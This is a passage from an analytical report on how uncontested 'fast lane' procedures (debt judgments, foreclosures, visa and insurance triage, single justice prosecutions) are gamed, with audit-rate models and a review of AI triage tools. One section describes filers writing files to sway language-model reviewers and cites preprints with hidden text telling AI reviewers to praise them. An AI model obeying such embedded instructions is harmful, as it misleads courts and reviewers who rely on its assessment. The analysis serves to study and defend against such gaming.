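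The burden can also be unequal. If some families have to pay $10 for a book, they can afford only 50 more, and deserving children whose families started with 100 to 149 books are kept out. Milli and colleagues show that raising accuracy widens such gaps between groups, using American credit scores as an example. Google's stricter demands after the libel frauds similarly hurt honest plaintiffs, who could no longer get pages removed even with genuine court orders.

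### Why silence is an unusual feature

A school can raise its requirement from 100 books to 200, but a court can't require less than no objection. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, analyze a feature with an upper limit. The deserving applicants are already at the limit, and the others gain by faking their way to it if that gets them accepted. Any threshold within the range therefore lets everybody in, and any threshold above it lets nobody in. Without audits, the decider does best to reject everybody if fewer than half of the applicants are deserving. If more than half are, it does best to accept everybody, which is roughly what courts do with unanswered debt claims.

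Silence also depends on someone else's conduct. A family controls its own books, but an objection comes from the absent party, and the filer influences it mainly through the notice. An honest filer can do little about a defendant who disputes a valid debt, but a dishonest one can produce silence through sewer service, in which the process server never delivers the notice. The standard models assume that gaming never saves effort, yet sewer service takes less work than honest delivery.

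The models also leave out the person harmed by a wrongful approval. Hardt and colleagues measure the decider's success by how often it labels a case correctly, so wrongly approving a claim counts the same as wrongly rejecting one. In a fast lane, the person harmed by a wrongful approval is absent and may not know that there is a case.

A decider can ask for a stronger sign than silence, such as a signed admission, but this helps only if the sign is harder for dishonest filers to produce than for honest ones. Forging an admission of libel costs next to nothing. A better sign would be for the supposed author of a review to log in to the account that posted it, which takes the real author a minute and is impossible for an invented one. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* builds a theory of legal evidence on this difference in difficulty.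 In its model, a party's fine depends on the evidence it presents, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how the party behaved. Deterrence comes from the difference in cost, not directly from finding the truth.

### What an opponent adds

In a contested case, the other side will usually mention what the filer left out, so the judge does not have to work it out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when a decision-maker can depend on this, assuming that the parties may withhold facts but cannot fake them.

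A skeptical decision-maker may need to hear from only one party. Suppose a judge knows that anyone with a sound claim to a debt can get the bank's statements. If the statements are missing, the judge assumes the claim is unsound, so filers who have them will produce them. This works only if the judge knows what a good file would contain and is willing to rule against a bad one. The New York courts that granted 97% of debt buyers' requests without the required proof did not meet the second condition.

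Competition can make up for a decision-maker who is not skeptical. If the two sides want opposite outcomes, each has reason to reveal the facts that the other hides, so even a credulous judge hears all of them. This works only if the opponent knows the facts and takes part. Victims of sewer service had the facts but could not take part because they did not know about the case. German borrowers with void loans received the payment order but did not know the law that made the loan void.

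A fast lane has no opposing party, so its decider must be skeptical. But skepticism about missing papers is not enough if the filer can forge them, which Milgrom and Roberts assume cannot happen. Someone then has to check the papers against information the filer did not supply.

### How many audits it takes

A *random audit* is a full check of cases picked by chance, whatever their apparent risk. Whether it deters a filer depends on four quantities. Let *g* be the filer's gain from a false entry, *p* the probability of an audit, *d* the probability that an audit exposes the false entry, and *F* the penalty. An exposed filer loses the gain and pays the penalty. The probability of exposure is *pd*, so the expected profit is

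(1 − *pd*)*g* − *pdF* = *g* − *pd*(*g* + *F*).

This is zero or less, and false entry fails to pay, when

*p* ≥ *g* / (*d*(*g* + *F*)).

Suppose a false claim is worth $2,000 and audits expose four out of five false entries. To make the claim unprofitable, the decider has to audit 25% of cases if the penalty is $8,000, but only 2.5% if it is $98,000.

| Chance that an audit exposes a false entry | Audit rate needed, $8,000 penalty | Audit rate needed, $98,000 penalty |
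|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 100% | 10% |
| 10% | impossible | 20% |
| 1% | impossible | impossible |

When *d* is below *g*/(*g* + *F*), even auditing every case would not deter gaming. That limit is 20% for the smaller penalty and 2% for the larger. In New York, a law firm employee checked one affidavit in 50 against the database that had produced it, so *d* was close to zero for wrong debts.

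Deterrence depends on the penalty the filer expects to pay. A company with $8,000 in the bank that faces a $98,000 fine will lose only $8,000, so deterring it takes an audit rate of 25%. The formula also assumes that a filer who is caught loses the gain. If the filer has moved the money abroad before the audit and the decider can't recover it, the condition becomes *p* ≥ *g*/(*dF*), or 31% with the $8,000 penalty.

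Deterring carelessness takes far fewer audits than deterring fraud. Suppose a debt buyer can save $20 by not checking a claim, but would lose the same $10,000 as the fraudster if an audit showed that it hadn't checked. An audit rate of 0.25% is then enough to deter it, if the auditors penalize unchecked claims even when they turn out to be true. Much of the harm in debt cases and foreclosures probably came from filers who skipped such checks.

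Ebrahimi and Franceschetti derive the same condition in a more general model and show how an honest alternative changes it. In their example, being accepted is worth 1 to a loan applicant. Inflating a figure for assets costs 0.2, earning a genuine credential costs 0.6, and an applicant whose fake is exposed ends up 2 worse off than one who gets away with it. At an exposure rate of 5%, faking costs 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. At 40%, it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The applicant switches at 20%. If the applicant had no honest route worth taking, it would take a 40% exposure rate to deter faking.

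High-volume filers can spread their risk across many cases, so their expected profit from false entries depends on what happens after one is exposed. Suppose the chance of exposure is 1% per case, far below what would deter a single $2,000 false entry with an $8,000 penalty. If each case is treated separately, every extra false entry adds $1,900 in expected profit, however many the filer makes. If one exposure leads the decider to reopen and cancel all of the filer's cases but charge only one penalty, the filer does best with about 95 false entries and expects to make about $68,000. If the filer also has to pay the penalty on each false entry, it does best with 11 and expects about $10,500. Reopening everything limits the scale of a fraud but does not deter the first false entry, which still has an expected profit of $1,900.

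### Why more audits can be worse

Audits can also penalize honest filers by mistake. Suppose this happens in 1% of audits of honest filers. At the 25% audit rate, 2.5 of every thousand honest filers lose $10,000 each, an average of $25 per honest filer. At 50%, the average rises to $50 with no added benefit, because false entry was already unprofitable at 25%.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove more generally that welfare is highest at the audit rate that just deters gaming. Auditing beyond that rate only harms honest applicants, who stop applying if the rate is high enough. The proof requires the accuracy gained by deterring gamers to outweigh the harm from mistaken flags, which it easily does when flags are rarely mistaken.

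The $98,000 penalty with a 2.5% audit rate gives the same deterrence. The average cost to honest filers is again $25, but now one in 4,000 of them loses $100,000. A decider that does not bear the cost of false accusations prefers this version because it needs fewer audits, which are expensive. If the harm to a filer grows faster than the amount lost, as it does when a penalty ruins somebody, society is better off with smaller penalties and more audits.

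In this part of the model all the gamers are alike, so they all give up at the same audit rate. When people differ in how much they stand to lose, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that it is usually best to deter those with the most to lose and tolerate the rest, because deterring the last few costs too much. Some remaining fraud therefore doesn't prove that an audit program has failed. In a fast lane, that fraud harms the absent parties, so a decider that counts only its own costs will tolerate too much of it.

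Audits must also cover every way a filer can game the system. A filer who can either suppress the notice or invent a recipient stops only if neither is profitable. New York's GPS trackers made it riskier to invent a visit, and some servers then apparently made the visits but invented relatives as recipients. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that choosing what to inspect is NP-hard when the number of audits has a fixed cap and people have overlapping ways to game.

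### Which cases to audit

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, give conditions under which choosing cases to audit at random is the best policy, even when some look more suspicious than others. They consider agencies that award benefits based partly on what applicants say about themselves. An agency can audit a limited number of applicants, and anyone it catches lying gets no benefit and pays a fine.

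If everyone above a fixed score gets the benefit, the agency should audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. A report is suspicious if, given the agency's own records, the applicant could have gained by lying. Every lie that gets an applicant over the threshold is worth the same, so if the agency audited some kinds of suspicious report less often, liars would choose those kinds. The agency would then do better to move audits there until the rates were equal. Without audits, the only rule that gives nobody a reason to lie is one that ignores what applicants say.

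When there are only *k* places and the highest scores win, auditing the winners at random is close to the best policy, and finding the exact optimum is NP-hard. Let *B* be the number of audits and *c* the fine as a multiple of the value of a place. Under random auditing, the incentive to lie exceeds the lowest achievable level by at most 1 − (1 + *c*)*B*/*k* of the value of a place. With 100 places and a fine of four times the value, this excess is at most a quarter of the value with 15 audits and zero with 20. The audit condition gives the same 20% audit rate for an $8,000 penalty on a $2,000 gain when *d* is 1.

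Estornell and colleagues assume that *d* is 1, meaning an audit always exposes a lie, and that the only drawback of lying is the risk of an audit. They also calculate one person's incentive to lie when everyone else is honest. The policy that minimizes this incentive doesn't necessarily catch the most liars.

By their definition, almost every uncontested case in a fast lane is suspicious, because the filer could have gained by causing the other side's silence. Exempting filers who look reliable from audits would show dishonest filers what to imitate. An exemption is safe only if it depends on something the filer can't alter, such as the court's own record that it delivered the notice.

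The policy also spreads a fixed number of audits over however many suspicious reports arrive. With 250 audits a month, a lane with 1,000 cases has a 25% audit rate. If filers send in 10,000 cases, the rate drops to 2.5% and they gain from false entry again. To keep the deterrent, the decider must hold the rate constant and increase the number of audits as filings grow.

### Testing a fixed rule

Most decision-makers prefer to check the cases that seem risky. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) found that choosing US air passengers for closer searches by their profile could work worse than choosing them at random. A terrorist group can send members on harmless trips to see whom the system picks, then use those it doesn't pick for an attack.

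The same weakness exists wherever a filer can submit many cases to a fixed rule. If the rule flags 90% of the forms that a false claim could take, a filer who tries 20 different forms has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes. The filer can then use that form for every later claim, and the rule will stop none of them. A 10% random audit catches far fewer false claims at first, but the filer learns nothing by testing it. If audits always expose false entries, it has a 96% chance of catching at least one of the filer's next 30 false claims.

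Keeping the rule secret does not solve this. Hardt and colleagues note that a secret rule may leak and that outsiders can often work it out from the decisions. But the decider can safely announce that it audits 10% of cases, as long as it draws them after filers have committed themselves.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated audits in which a company reports a figure about its own conduct in each of 12 rounds and an auditor checks some of them. One simulated company knew in advance which rounds would be checked. It told the truth in those rounds and overstated the figure by five percentage points in the others. The auditor never caught it, even when the rounds to check were drawn at random. Auditing every round after a suspicious result did not help either, because the checks never found anything suspicious.

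When the auditor kept secret which four rounds had been drawn for audit, it caught the company in all 30 runs. A company that overstated the figure every time lasted 1.3 rounds on average. One that guessed the audit dates and was honest only on those lasted 2.1 rounds.

These companies were easy to catch because they cheated so much. The one that guessed misreported in eight of 12 rounds and could escape only by guessing all four dates, a one-in-495 chance. A private draw therefore limits how much a company can cheat, but a company that misreported in only one round would still escape two times in three.

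The simulated companies could also avoid detection by supplying less evidence. With 1,000 records behind a report, the auditor treated any gap above about 3.1 points as a misstatement. With 100 records, it had to allow for 9.8 points of chance variation, so a five-point overstatement passed in every round. The company had lowered *d* to zero without affecting *p*. Requiring at least 500 records exposed the company at the first audit, but would also flag an honest company that had few records.

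This benchmark uses synthetic data, and its auditor always knows the true figure. Nobody in it has anything to gain or lose, and the companies do not change their behavior when the auditor catches them. The benchmark can therefore show which schemes an auditor would detect, but not which ones a penalty would deter.

### Telling misreporting from real change

If a filer's uncontested cases suddenly increase, the filer may have begun to suppress notices, or it may have stopped filing doubtful claims. The same ambiguity arises in Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, which pays private insurers more for sicker members. Insurers that report more illness than average say they are better at finding it, while critics say they exaggerate.

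*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) separates false diagnoses from real ones by looking at what happens to patients afterwards. A real illness raises a person's risk of dying, but a false diagnosis does not. Suppose that, where nobody gains by exaggerating, people with a certain illness are 10 percentage points more likely to die within the year than similar people without it. If the gap between an insurer's members with and without that diagnosis is only seven points, about 30% of its diagnoses of that illness are false.

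The method was tested on people who had moved from the government's own plan to a private insurer. The estimated share of false reports was close to zero, as expected, for two diagnoses that bring no extra payment, but well above zero for two that do. One of the diagnoses that bring extra payment was a form of malnutrition that the government later removed from the payment formula. The true rates are unknown, so the near-zero estimates for the diagnoses without extra payment are the main evidence that the method works.

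The method needs clean data for comparison. It also assumes that the researchers have measured everything that affects both the diagnosis and the risk of death, that the illness is equally dangerous in both groups, and that insurers never leave out a true diagnosis that pays.

A fast lane could use the same idea, because real consent also has consequences. Defendants who knew about a debt case and had no objection should rarely protest when the deductions from their wages begin. A filer whose silent defendants protest unusually often has probably been suppressing notices. Cases in which the court delivered the papers itself could supply the clean data. The estimates would be noisy, though, because few defendants ever ask to reopen a default judgment, and Zapzalka and colleagues show that precision collapses when the later consequence is weak.

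Ranking filers is easier than measuring how much each of them cheats. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one insurer reports that 10% of its members have an illness when 5% do, and another reports 14% when 12% do. The second insurer collects more money per member, but the first exaggerates more. Chang and colleagues' method estimates what each insurer would have reported about the same people. They prove that this correctly ranks insurers by their willingness to game, but does not reveal how much each one games.

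In synthetic data with 20 parties that served very different populations, seven audits guided by the best version of the method found 86% of the five worst offenders. A standard method for detecting anomalies found 52%, and ranking the parties by payout did worse than chance. When the populations were alike, its advantage disappeared. In a test on real Medicare data, with American states in place of insurers, the method's results correlated only weakly with the share of for-profit providers.

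The ranking assumes that any difference left after adjusting for the population is due to gaming, and that all parties face the same rewards and costs. A debt collector whose defendants move house often could rank badly for reasons the adjustment misses. The ranking is also based on past behavior, whereas the result by Estornell and colleagues concerns how people respond to a policy they know. Last year's cases can show which filers to look at now, but if the ranking decides every audit, filers will learn to resemble those that rank well.

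## AI triage: where it routes cases and how it can be gamed

A debt lawsuit enters the fast lane because the defendant did not answer. An AI triage system usually sends a case there because it resembles earlier cases that people approved, or because the details in the file match one another. Often nobody could object. When a tourist lies on a visa form, for example, the only other party is the department that reads it.

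### Canada's visitor visas

Canada's immigration department has used software to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India since 2018, and from all other countries since January 2022. The software approves the eligibility part of straightforward files, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. An officer still runs the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. Every other file goes to an officer for a full review. No tool can refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

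The department keeps most of the sorting rules secret to prevent fraud. According to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, officers wrote some of them and machine learning drew others from past decisions. One public example, from the department's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), is that files count as routine for certain applicants whom Canada had approved for a visit in the previous ten years. The same document puts the time saved on eligibility at 87% for non-complex files. In some other lanes, software can make the final approval without an officer. The department's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the electronic travel authorization, a light permit for visitors who don't need a visa, as one of these.

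The department sends a share of the automatically approved visa files for full human review, but does not give the percentage. Data scientists from the foreign ministry reviewed the model used for International Experience Canada, a work permit scheme, and warned that officers might check a file less strictly once they knew the software had approved its eligibility. The department replied in its *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* that staff fully assess a random sample twice a week. It also left the sorting rules out of the officers' manual so that officers would not rely on them.

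These samples mainly measure whether the software agrees with officers. If a forged bank statement fooled officers in the past, a rule learned from their decisions will probably accept similar files, and an officer who rereads the statement will probably accept it too. The chance that an audit exposes a false entry, which is part of the audit condition, can therefore be low even when the sampling is random.

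Treating past approval as a sign that a file is routine is also risky, because a fraud that works once makes the next application look safer. The Auditor General of Canada's *International Student Program reforms controlled growth, fell short on improving integrity* describes 800 study permits, issued between 2018 and 2023, whose holders had used forged documents or misrepresented facts. Of these people, 501 later applied to extend their permits or to work or stay as visitors, and the department approved 351. It also approved 105 of the 124 who applied for permanent residence. Officers probably made most of the original decisions, since the department's study permit tool only assigns files to them, but a triage rule based on past approvals would repeat any mistakes in those decisions.

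Since 2023 the department has used a separate tool to find patterns in cases where officers confirmed fraud, so the patterns come only from fraud that someone caught. The department uses them to pick incoming applications for verification. The results don't go directly to the officer deciding the case, which protects applicants from being refused because a computer flagged them.

### Insurance claims and benefits

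An insurer loses its own money on a false claim, so it has a better reason to check than a court clerk does. Lemonade, an American insurer, said that software handled about 55% of its claims from start to finish at the end of 2025. Customers support a claim with receipts, purchase details and sometimes a police report, and record a video explaining what happened. A bot called AI Jim passes a claim to staff if it is not authorized to settle it or finds something worrying. Otherwise it often pays or declines the claim within seconds. Unlike the Canadian tools, it can turn people down, but those people at least know about the decision.

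In Germany, the insurer Allianz processed 49.7% of its pet insurance claims without human involvement in 2025. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, software reads the invoice, checks details such as the date and policy number against the policy data, and sends uncertain cases to staff. Privacy notices tell customers when a claim may be handled fully automatically, and customers can always reach a person. An invoice for a treatment that never took place would pass the date and policy checks, and catching it would take a call to the vet.

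Insurers have a financial incentive to pay quickly. Lemonade says its cost of handling a pet claim fell from $65 to $14, and credits AI. If a false claim costs $400, saving $51 per claim covers the loss even if automation lets in one extra false claim for every eight it handles. A sensible insurer will therefore tolerate some fraud, and honest customers will pay for it in their premiums.

In July 2025, Allianz launched a system in Australia for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in power cuts. One program checks that the policy covers the loss, another looks for a weather event matching the claim, and a third looks for signs of fraud. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* says that a person always makes the payout decision, after reading a summary written by the software. The weather data does not come from the customer, so it can expose a claim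 for a storm that never happened. But a real storm supports every claim from the district, including those from people who lost no food. A person with a long queue of summaries may also start approving claims without checking them, much like the signers in the foreclosure cases, although no evidence shows this happening at Allianz.

Software can also sort benefit cases by how much is at stake. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that sorts a backlog of recalculations for Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. It moves cases with a significant effect on claimants or the program to the front. This is a sensible use of officers' time, but it could favor anyone who keeps each false amount small.

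### A checker for default judgments in Los Angeles

Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. They spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt-buyer cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three law students read each file, taking 14 minutes on average.

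The court should have refused about 4% of the judgments, for instance because the debt was too old to sue on. Another 10% were for too much money, and 32% needed corrections before being granted. In one part of the sample, the court refused none of the 92 requests, though six had defects that should have stopped them. If the 4% holds for all 30,000 requests, the court wrongly grants about 1,200 judgments a year. The sample is small, so anything from about 500 to 2,500 is plausible.

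Worledge and colleagues built the Default Assistant to help with the checking. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages, and a language model picks out the quotes and tables that matter. A simpler program then discards any quote it can't find in the file, so the model can't rely on a sentence it made up. The model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the highlighted passages, and a person decides.

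In the test, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the tool. The reported 6% gain in accuracy means that the average error rate fell from about 11.6% to 6.3%, or by nearly half. Pew Charitable Trusts cites a 53% reduction, based on preliminary results. Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. In each group, 11 reviews concerned a case the court should have refused, and students with the tool caught nine of them, against eight without it. The clearest improvement in catching errors was on judgments for too much money, where students with the tool caught 17 of 18 instead of 11.

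The tool may not save the court any time. Based on the reported averages, a full review took students nearly six minutes without the tool and a little over four with it, which is about what the court's staff spend now. Staff have more practice and would probably be faster than the students. The benefit would be a better check for roughly the same effort. Instead of using software, a court could hire four more full-time staff to read every file as slowly as the auditors did, which would take about 7,000 hours a year.

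All seven requirements concern papers that the filer submits. The tool can detect that a debt is too old or that the balance in the complaint differs from the one in the exhibits, which are problems a missing defendant could have raised. It cannot detect that the defendant moved away years ago, that someone else ran up the debt, or that the process server threw the papers away. Every file in the audit contained a valid sworn declaration, but the robo-signed foreclosures also contained sworn declarations that appeared valid.

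The tool is still a prototype, and a year-long study with the court is planned. A separate question is whether defendants would be told about it. Los Angeles judges are also trying a program called Learned Hand, which helps them write rulings on civil motions. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reported that the court's chief executive, David Slayton, said state rules require judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI but do not require disclosure.

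### A lane that both sides choose

The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, offers an AI Arbitrator for commercial and construction disputes that two parties can argue on documents alone. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, both sides must agree to use it, or the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The software summarizes each side's arguments and evidence, and the parties correct and comment on the summaries. The software then analyzes the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator edits and issues.

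A party who does not respond has not opted in to this process. The parties see the software's summaries, so if it misreads an invoice, the side harmed by the error can point it out. They never see its analysis of the issues or its draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch a mistake there before the award goes out. The association estimates savings of 20–25% of the time and at least 35% of the cost, which is less than a lane with no human review could offer.

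| System | What makes a case routine | What software does alone | Who can object to a mistake | Random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian visitor visas | Secret rules, including some past approvals | Approves eligibility | Nobody, if it approves a false file | A share of approvals, size not given |
| Lemonade claims | The bot has authority and finds no concerns | Pays or declines | The customer, if it declines | None described |
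| Allianz pet claims, Germany | Details match the policy | Handles the whole claim | The customer | None described |
| Los Angeles prototype | Nothing; it reads each file it is given | Recommends | The defendant, if they know of the case | Not yet in use |
| AI Arbitrator | Both sides opt in | Drafts | Both sides, up to the draft | A person reviews every case |

### What changes when software does the sorting

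Paper-based lanes already had mass production, and in the 1980s the German court computer was issuing orders nobody had examined. One difference with AI triage is that a single model's blind spot applies to every case. Suppose that clerks miss one forged document in ten, roughly at random. If a gang submits 1,000 copies of the same forgery, the clerks catch about 900, and somebody notices. A model that misses one kind of forgery in ten will catch nearly all 1,000 copies or hardly any. The uniformity also makes the damage easier to repair, because the operator can rerun a corrected model over all its old cases, which a court can't do with clerks.

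A filer can also test a fixed model, as research on airline passenger profiling showed for fixed rules in general. The Canadian tools never refuse an application, and the department expects officers to approve most of the visitor record applications (requests to stay longer in Canada) that its software passes on to them. This helps honest applicants, but it also means that an agent who sent in many slightly different applications would lose little on those the software did not approve, and might guess from the processing times which ones it had approved. When an insurer pays within seconds, the filer learns the result at once. These are inferences from how the systems work, not reports of anyone testing them this way.

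AI has also made convincing documents easy to produce, which matters most where reviewers judge a document by how it looks. Canada's immigration department instead asks schools to confirm the letters of acceptance that foreign students submit with their applications. Between December 2023 and September 2025 it checked 841,403 letters, and schools confirmed 94.1% of them. The system flagged 12,131 letters for potential fraud, and schools had canceled another 8,666. A forgery fails this check however convincing it looks, unless someone at the school is in on the fraud.

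The newest problem is that the text under review can influence the reviewer. A language model reads the whole file, so the filer can write it to sway the model, which wouldn't work on a program that only compares an interest rate with a ceiling. Filers can persuade human readers too, but a judge won't follow instructions written into an exhibit, as a model might. The Los Angeles tool quotes and verifies passages, which guards against text the model invents but not against false claims in the filing itself. The test could not show how much this matters, because the files dated from 2023 and 2024, when no debt buyer had any reason to write for the tool.

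### Exploitation on record

Some researchers have already tried to influence AI reviewers. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research preprints, by authors at 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained hidden text telling AI systems to review them favorably. One of the professors involved defended the text as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI. That may be true in some cases, but the text would have helped the paper either way. The 17 preprints are only those found in one search, and the report did not establish that the hidden text got any paper accepted.

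Faked images and videos have appeared in refund claims. Wired reported in December 2025 that a buyer in China had sent a seller of live crabs videos that appeared to show the crabs dead. The number of male and female crabs changed from one video to the next. The police concluded that the videos were fabricated and detained the buyer for eight days. Forter, which sells fraud detection, told the magazine that doctored images in refund claims had risen by more than 15% that year. Without a starting figure, the increase doesn't show how common such images are, and Forter benefits from concern about fraud. An automatic refund lane has no opponent like the crab seller, who had expert knowledge and a reason to look closely.

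Canada's immigration department has also found applications faked with AI, according to its written answers reported in *AI Reshaping Canada's Immigration Fraud Battle* (Alota, 2026). It would not describe the methods or say how many it had found. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer in Alberta, says online applications let networks abroad produce realistic fake documents on a scale not seen before. Amandeep Hayer, a lawyer in British Columbia, thinks people exaggerate AI's role, since anyone determined to commit fraud will find a way.

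In all these cases somebody put false or manipulative material into a file. None of the reports describes a filer who worked out a triage system's rule and shaped cases to fit it. Gaming AI triage in this way remains an inference from older fast lanes, where filers did it repeatedly. MediaMuv looked for songs nobody was collecting on, and Nicholas Doveton declared an estate just below the tax threshold. The inference is reasonable because the rewards are similar and testing is easier. A filer who did it well would not appear in any report, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has done it.

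### Reading every file, and helping people answer

AI may well make some fast lanes harder to cheat. A program that reads every file would have flagged the New York debt buyers' requests that courts granted without the required proof. Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 that make debt plaintiffs file documents such as a recent statement or the chain of title, and require courts to confirm them. California, Connecticut and Minnesota have similar requirements, but Pew Charitable Trusts says courts there may not be examining the documents thoroughly. Software could read them cheaply.

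AI triage can also be less likely than a hurried person to reject an honest filer's case. In the Los Angeles trial, students with the tool wrongly rejected 9% of the cases that deserved judgment, compared with 18% without it. Either error rate would be a nuisance for debt buyers, but they hear about a refusal and can file again, while a defendant may not hear about a wrong approval in time to object.

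Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* describes a second tool that the same partnership between Stanford and the Los Angeles court is building, which directs people without lawyers to legal help suited to their case. The Boston trial of mailed answer forms suggests that such help would matter. An AI system could also explain a summons in the reader's own language, which the court in Austin did not do for its Spanish speakers. None of these measures would help someone who never received the court papers.

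Filers have the technology too. David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who worked on the Los Angeles tool, told The New York Times (*It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court*, 2026) that debt buyers can now analyze large batches of old accounts and make money on smaller balances. Only about 6% of people sued for debt in Los Angeles respond. If better help doubled that to 12%, unanswered cases would fall from 94 to 88 per hundred, but a 7% rise in filings would bring the total number of unanswered cases back to about where it started.

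## What the cases share, where they differ and which safeguards follow

Builders of AI triage systems can learn from six older fast lanes that went wrong. In each, someone had the right to object to a bad case but usually stayed silent.

| Lane | What counted as uncontested | Who could have objected | How that failed | How it came to light | What changed, and the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
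| Foreclosures, New Jersey and New York | No answer challenging the lender's right to foreclose | The homeowner | Few took part, and people who had not read the affidavits signed them | Bank employees' testimony in lawsuits | Lawyers had to vouch for the papers; New York filings fell 78%, then recovered |
| Debt lawsuits, New York City | No answer by the deadline | The alleged debtor | Process servers swore to deliveries they had not made | Lawyers compared the servers' logs | GPS records and a letter from the clerk; crude fraud became harder, the rest is unmeasured |
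| Wills, England | No caveat | Relatives | They did not know about the estate | Heir hunters compared wills | The public list gives fewer details; effect unknown |
| Libel orders, United States | A signed admission | The author of the web page | Filers invented a defendant or recruited one | Yelp told one author, and two lawyers then compared filings | Google asked for more proof; honest plaintiffs suffered and forgeries continued |
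| Payment orders, Germany | No objection form | The borrower | Borrowers did not know their loans were void | Court rulings and a study of consumer loans | A ban on expensive loans; other unfair terms can still pass |
| Royalties, YouTube | No dispute | The song's owner | The notice went to whoever uploaded the video | Musicians' complaints and a criminal investigation | Two prison sentences; courts ordered repayment of 14% of the money |

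As far as the public record shows, none of the institutions running these lanes found the problem by checking its own approvals. In the debt, will and libel cases, outsiders found it by comparing files that looked normal individually. The operator of an AI triage system already holds all the files, so it could make the same comparison.

### Different reasons for silence

Many New York debtors might have answered a letter that reached them, but a letter doesn't help when a libel defendant is invented, because the filer answers it. Nobody knew whom to write to about the unclaimed estates and many of MediaMuv's songs. In the foreclosures, the problem was the number of cases. The German borrowers received notice, but it did not tell them that the loan was void.

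Blocking one route can push filers to another, as when some New York process servers apparently responded to the GPS rules by claiming to have served relatives who did not exist. A safeguard therefore needs a second one aimed at whatever the filer will try next.

### Railway fares: a failure without fraud

About 59,000 ineligible cases passed through a fast lane in the criminal courts of England and Wales, apparently without anybody lying. The lane, called the *single justice procedure*, dates from 2015. One magistrate, helped by a legal adviser, decides a minor charge on paper and in private. The accused can plead guilty by post or online, or ask for a hearing. If they do not reply, the magistrate decides without them. Levitt (2025), a justice minister, said the procedure was meant for straightforward, uncontested offences that carry no prison sentence. About 65% of magistrates' court cases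 go this way, according to the UK government's *Oversight and regulation of private prosecutors in the criminal justice system consultation* (2025). Some 63,000 a month end in a guilty plea or no reply.

A 2016 order lets train companies use the procedure for a short list of offences, mainly breaches of railway byelaws. The list leaves out section 5 of the Regulation of Railways Act 1889, which covers failing to show a ticket. Several companies used the procedure for section 5 charges anyway, mostly from 2020 on. According to *Train company prosecutions*, published by the courts service, HMCTS, each passenger's notice included the wording of the charge. Anyone who compared the notice with the order could have seen the mistake.

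For years nobody acted on it. Passengers had no reason to know about the order, and HMCTS says prosecutors are responsible for choosing the procedure. The magistrates and their advisers seem to have relied on the companies' choice. The problem surfaced when the Department for Transport told the Ministry of Justice about it.

In *Northern Trains Limited v Mark Ballington & Jade Wylie*, the chief magistrate, Goldspring (2024), took six of the convictions as test cases. The companies conceded that a single magistrate had no power to try section 5 charges, so the question was how to undo the convictions. Reopening each one would have meant notifying the parties and listing the case again at the original court. Goldspring instead declared the prosecutions void from the start. He accepted that an ordinary court would undoubtedly have found some of the passengers guilty, but the prosecutions were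 still void because the single magistrates had lacked the power to try them.

The ruling put the number of affected cases at over 74,000, but officials later identified about 59,000. The Railway Magazine's *Over 28,000 fare evasion prosecutions dropped* reported that Goldspring voided 28,631 prosecutions by the company Northern and 41 by another in a two-minute hearing. Repaying people has taken much longer. In January 2026, almost 17 months after the ruling, HMCTS was still writing to those affected and warned that it might not be able to trace some of them.

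In a related dispute, however, the convictions stood. South Eastern had prosecuted passengers who had lost an appeal against a penalty fare, which the regulations seemed to forbid unless the company had cancelled the fare in time. In February 2025 Goldspring held, in *South Eastern Trains Limited -v- Nana Monteiro and also -v- Lejhae Levy*, that the ban applied only while an appeal was pending. He added that a defendant has to raise this point, and that a court need not look for a defense nobody has put forward. A magistrate must therefore check whether the court may hear the case, but not whether a silent defendant has a good answer to it. The European Court of Justice asks more of judges when a consumer contract may contain unfair terms.

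### Checks before a case enters the lane

An eligibility check would have stopped every section 5 charge. A program would compare the offence with the list in the order, and the only upkeep would be updating the list. The rule has to come from the law, because magistrates had approved tens of thousands of section 5 charges and a model trained on past decisions would have learned that such charges were routine.

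The obvious way for a filer to get past an eligibility check is to relabel the case. The train companies could probably have charged many of the same passengers under the byelaws, which make it an offence to travel without a valid ticket, regardless of intent. According to the rail regulator's *Independent review of train operators' revenue protection practices* (Office of Rail and Road, 2025), byelaw charges rose by 52% between 2019 and 2023 while passenger numbers fell by 7%. An eligibility check would have made the prosecutions lawful, but not necessarily fairer.

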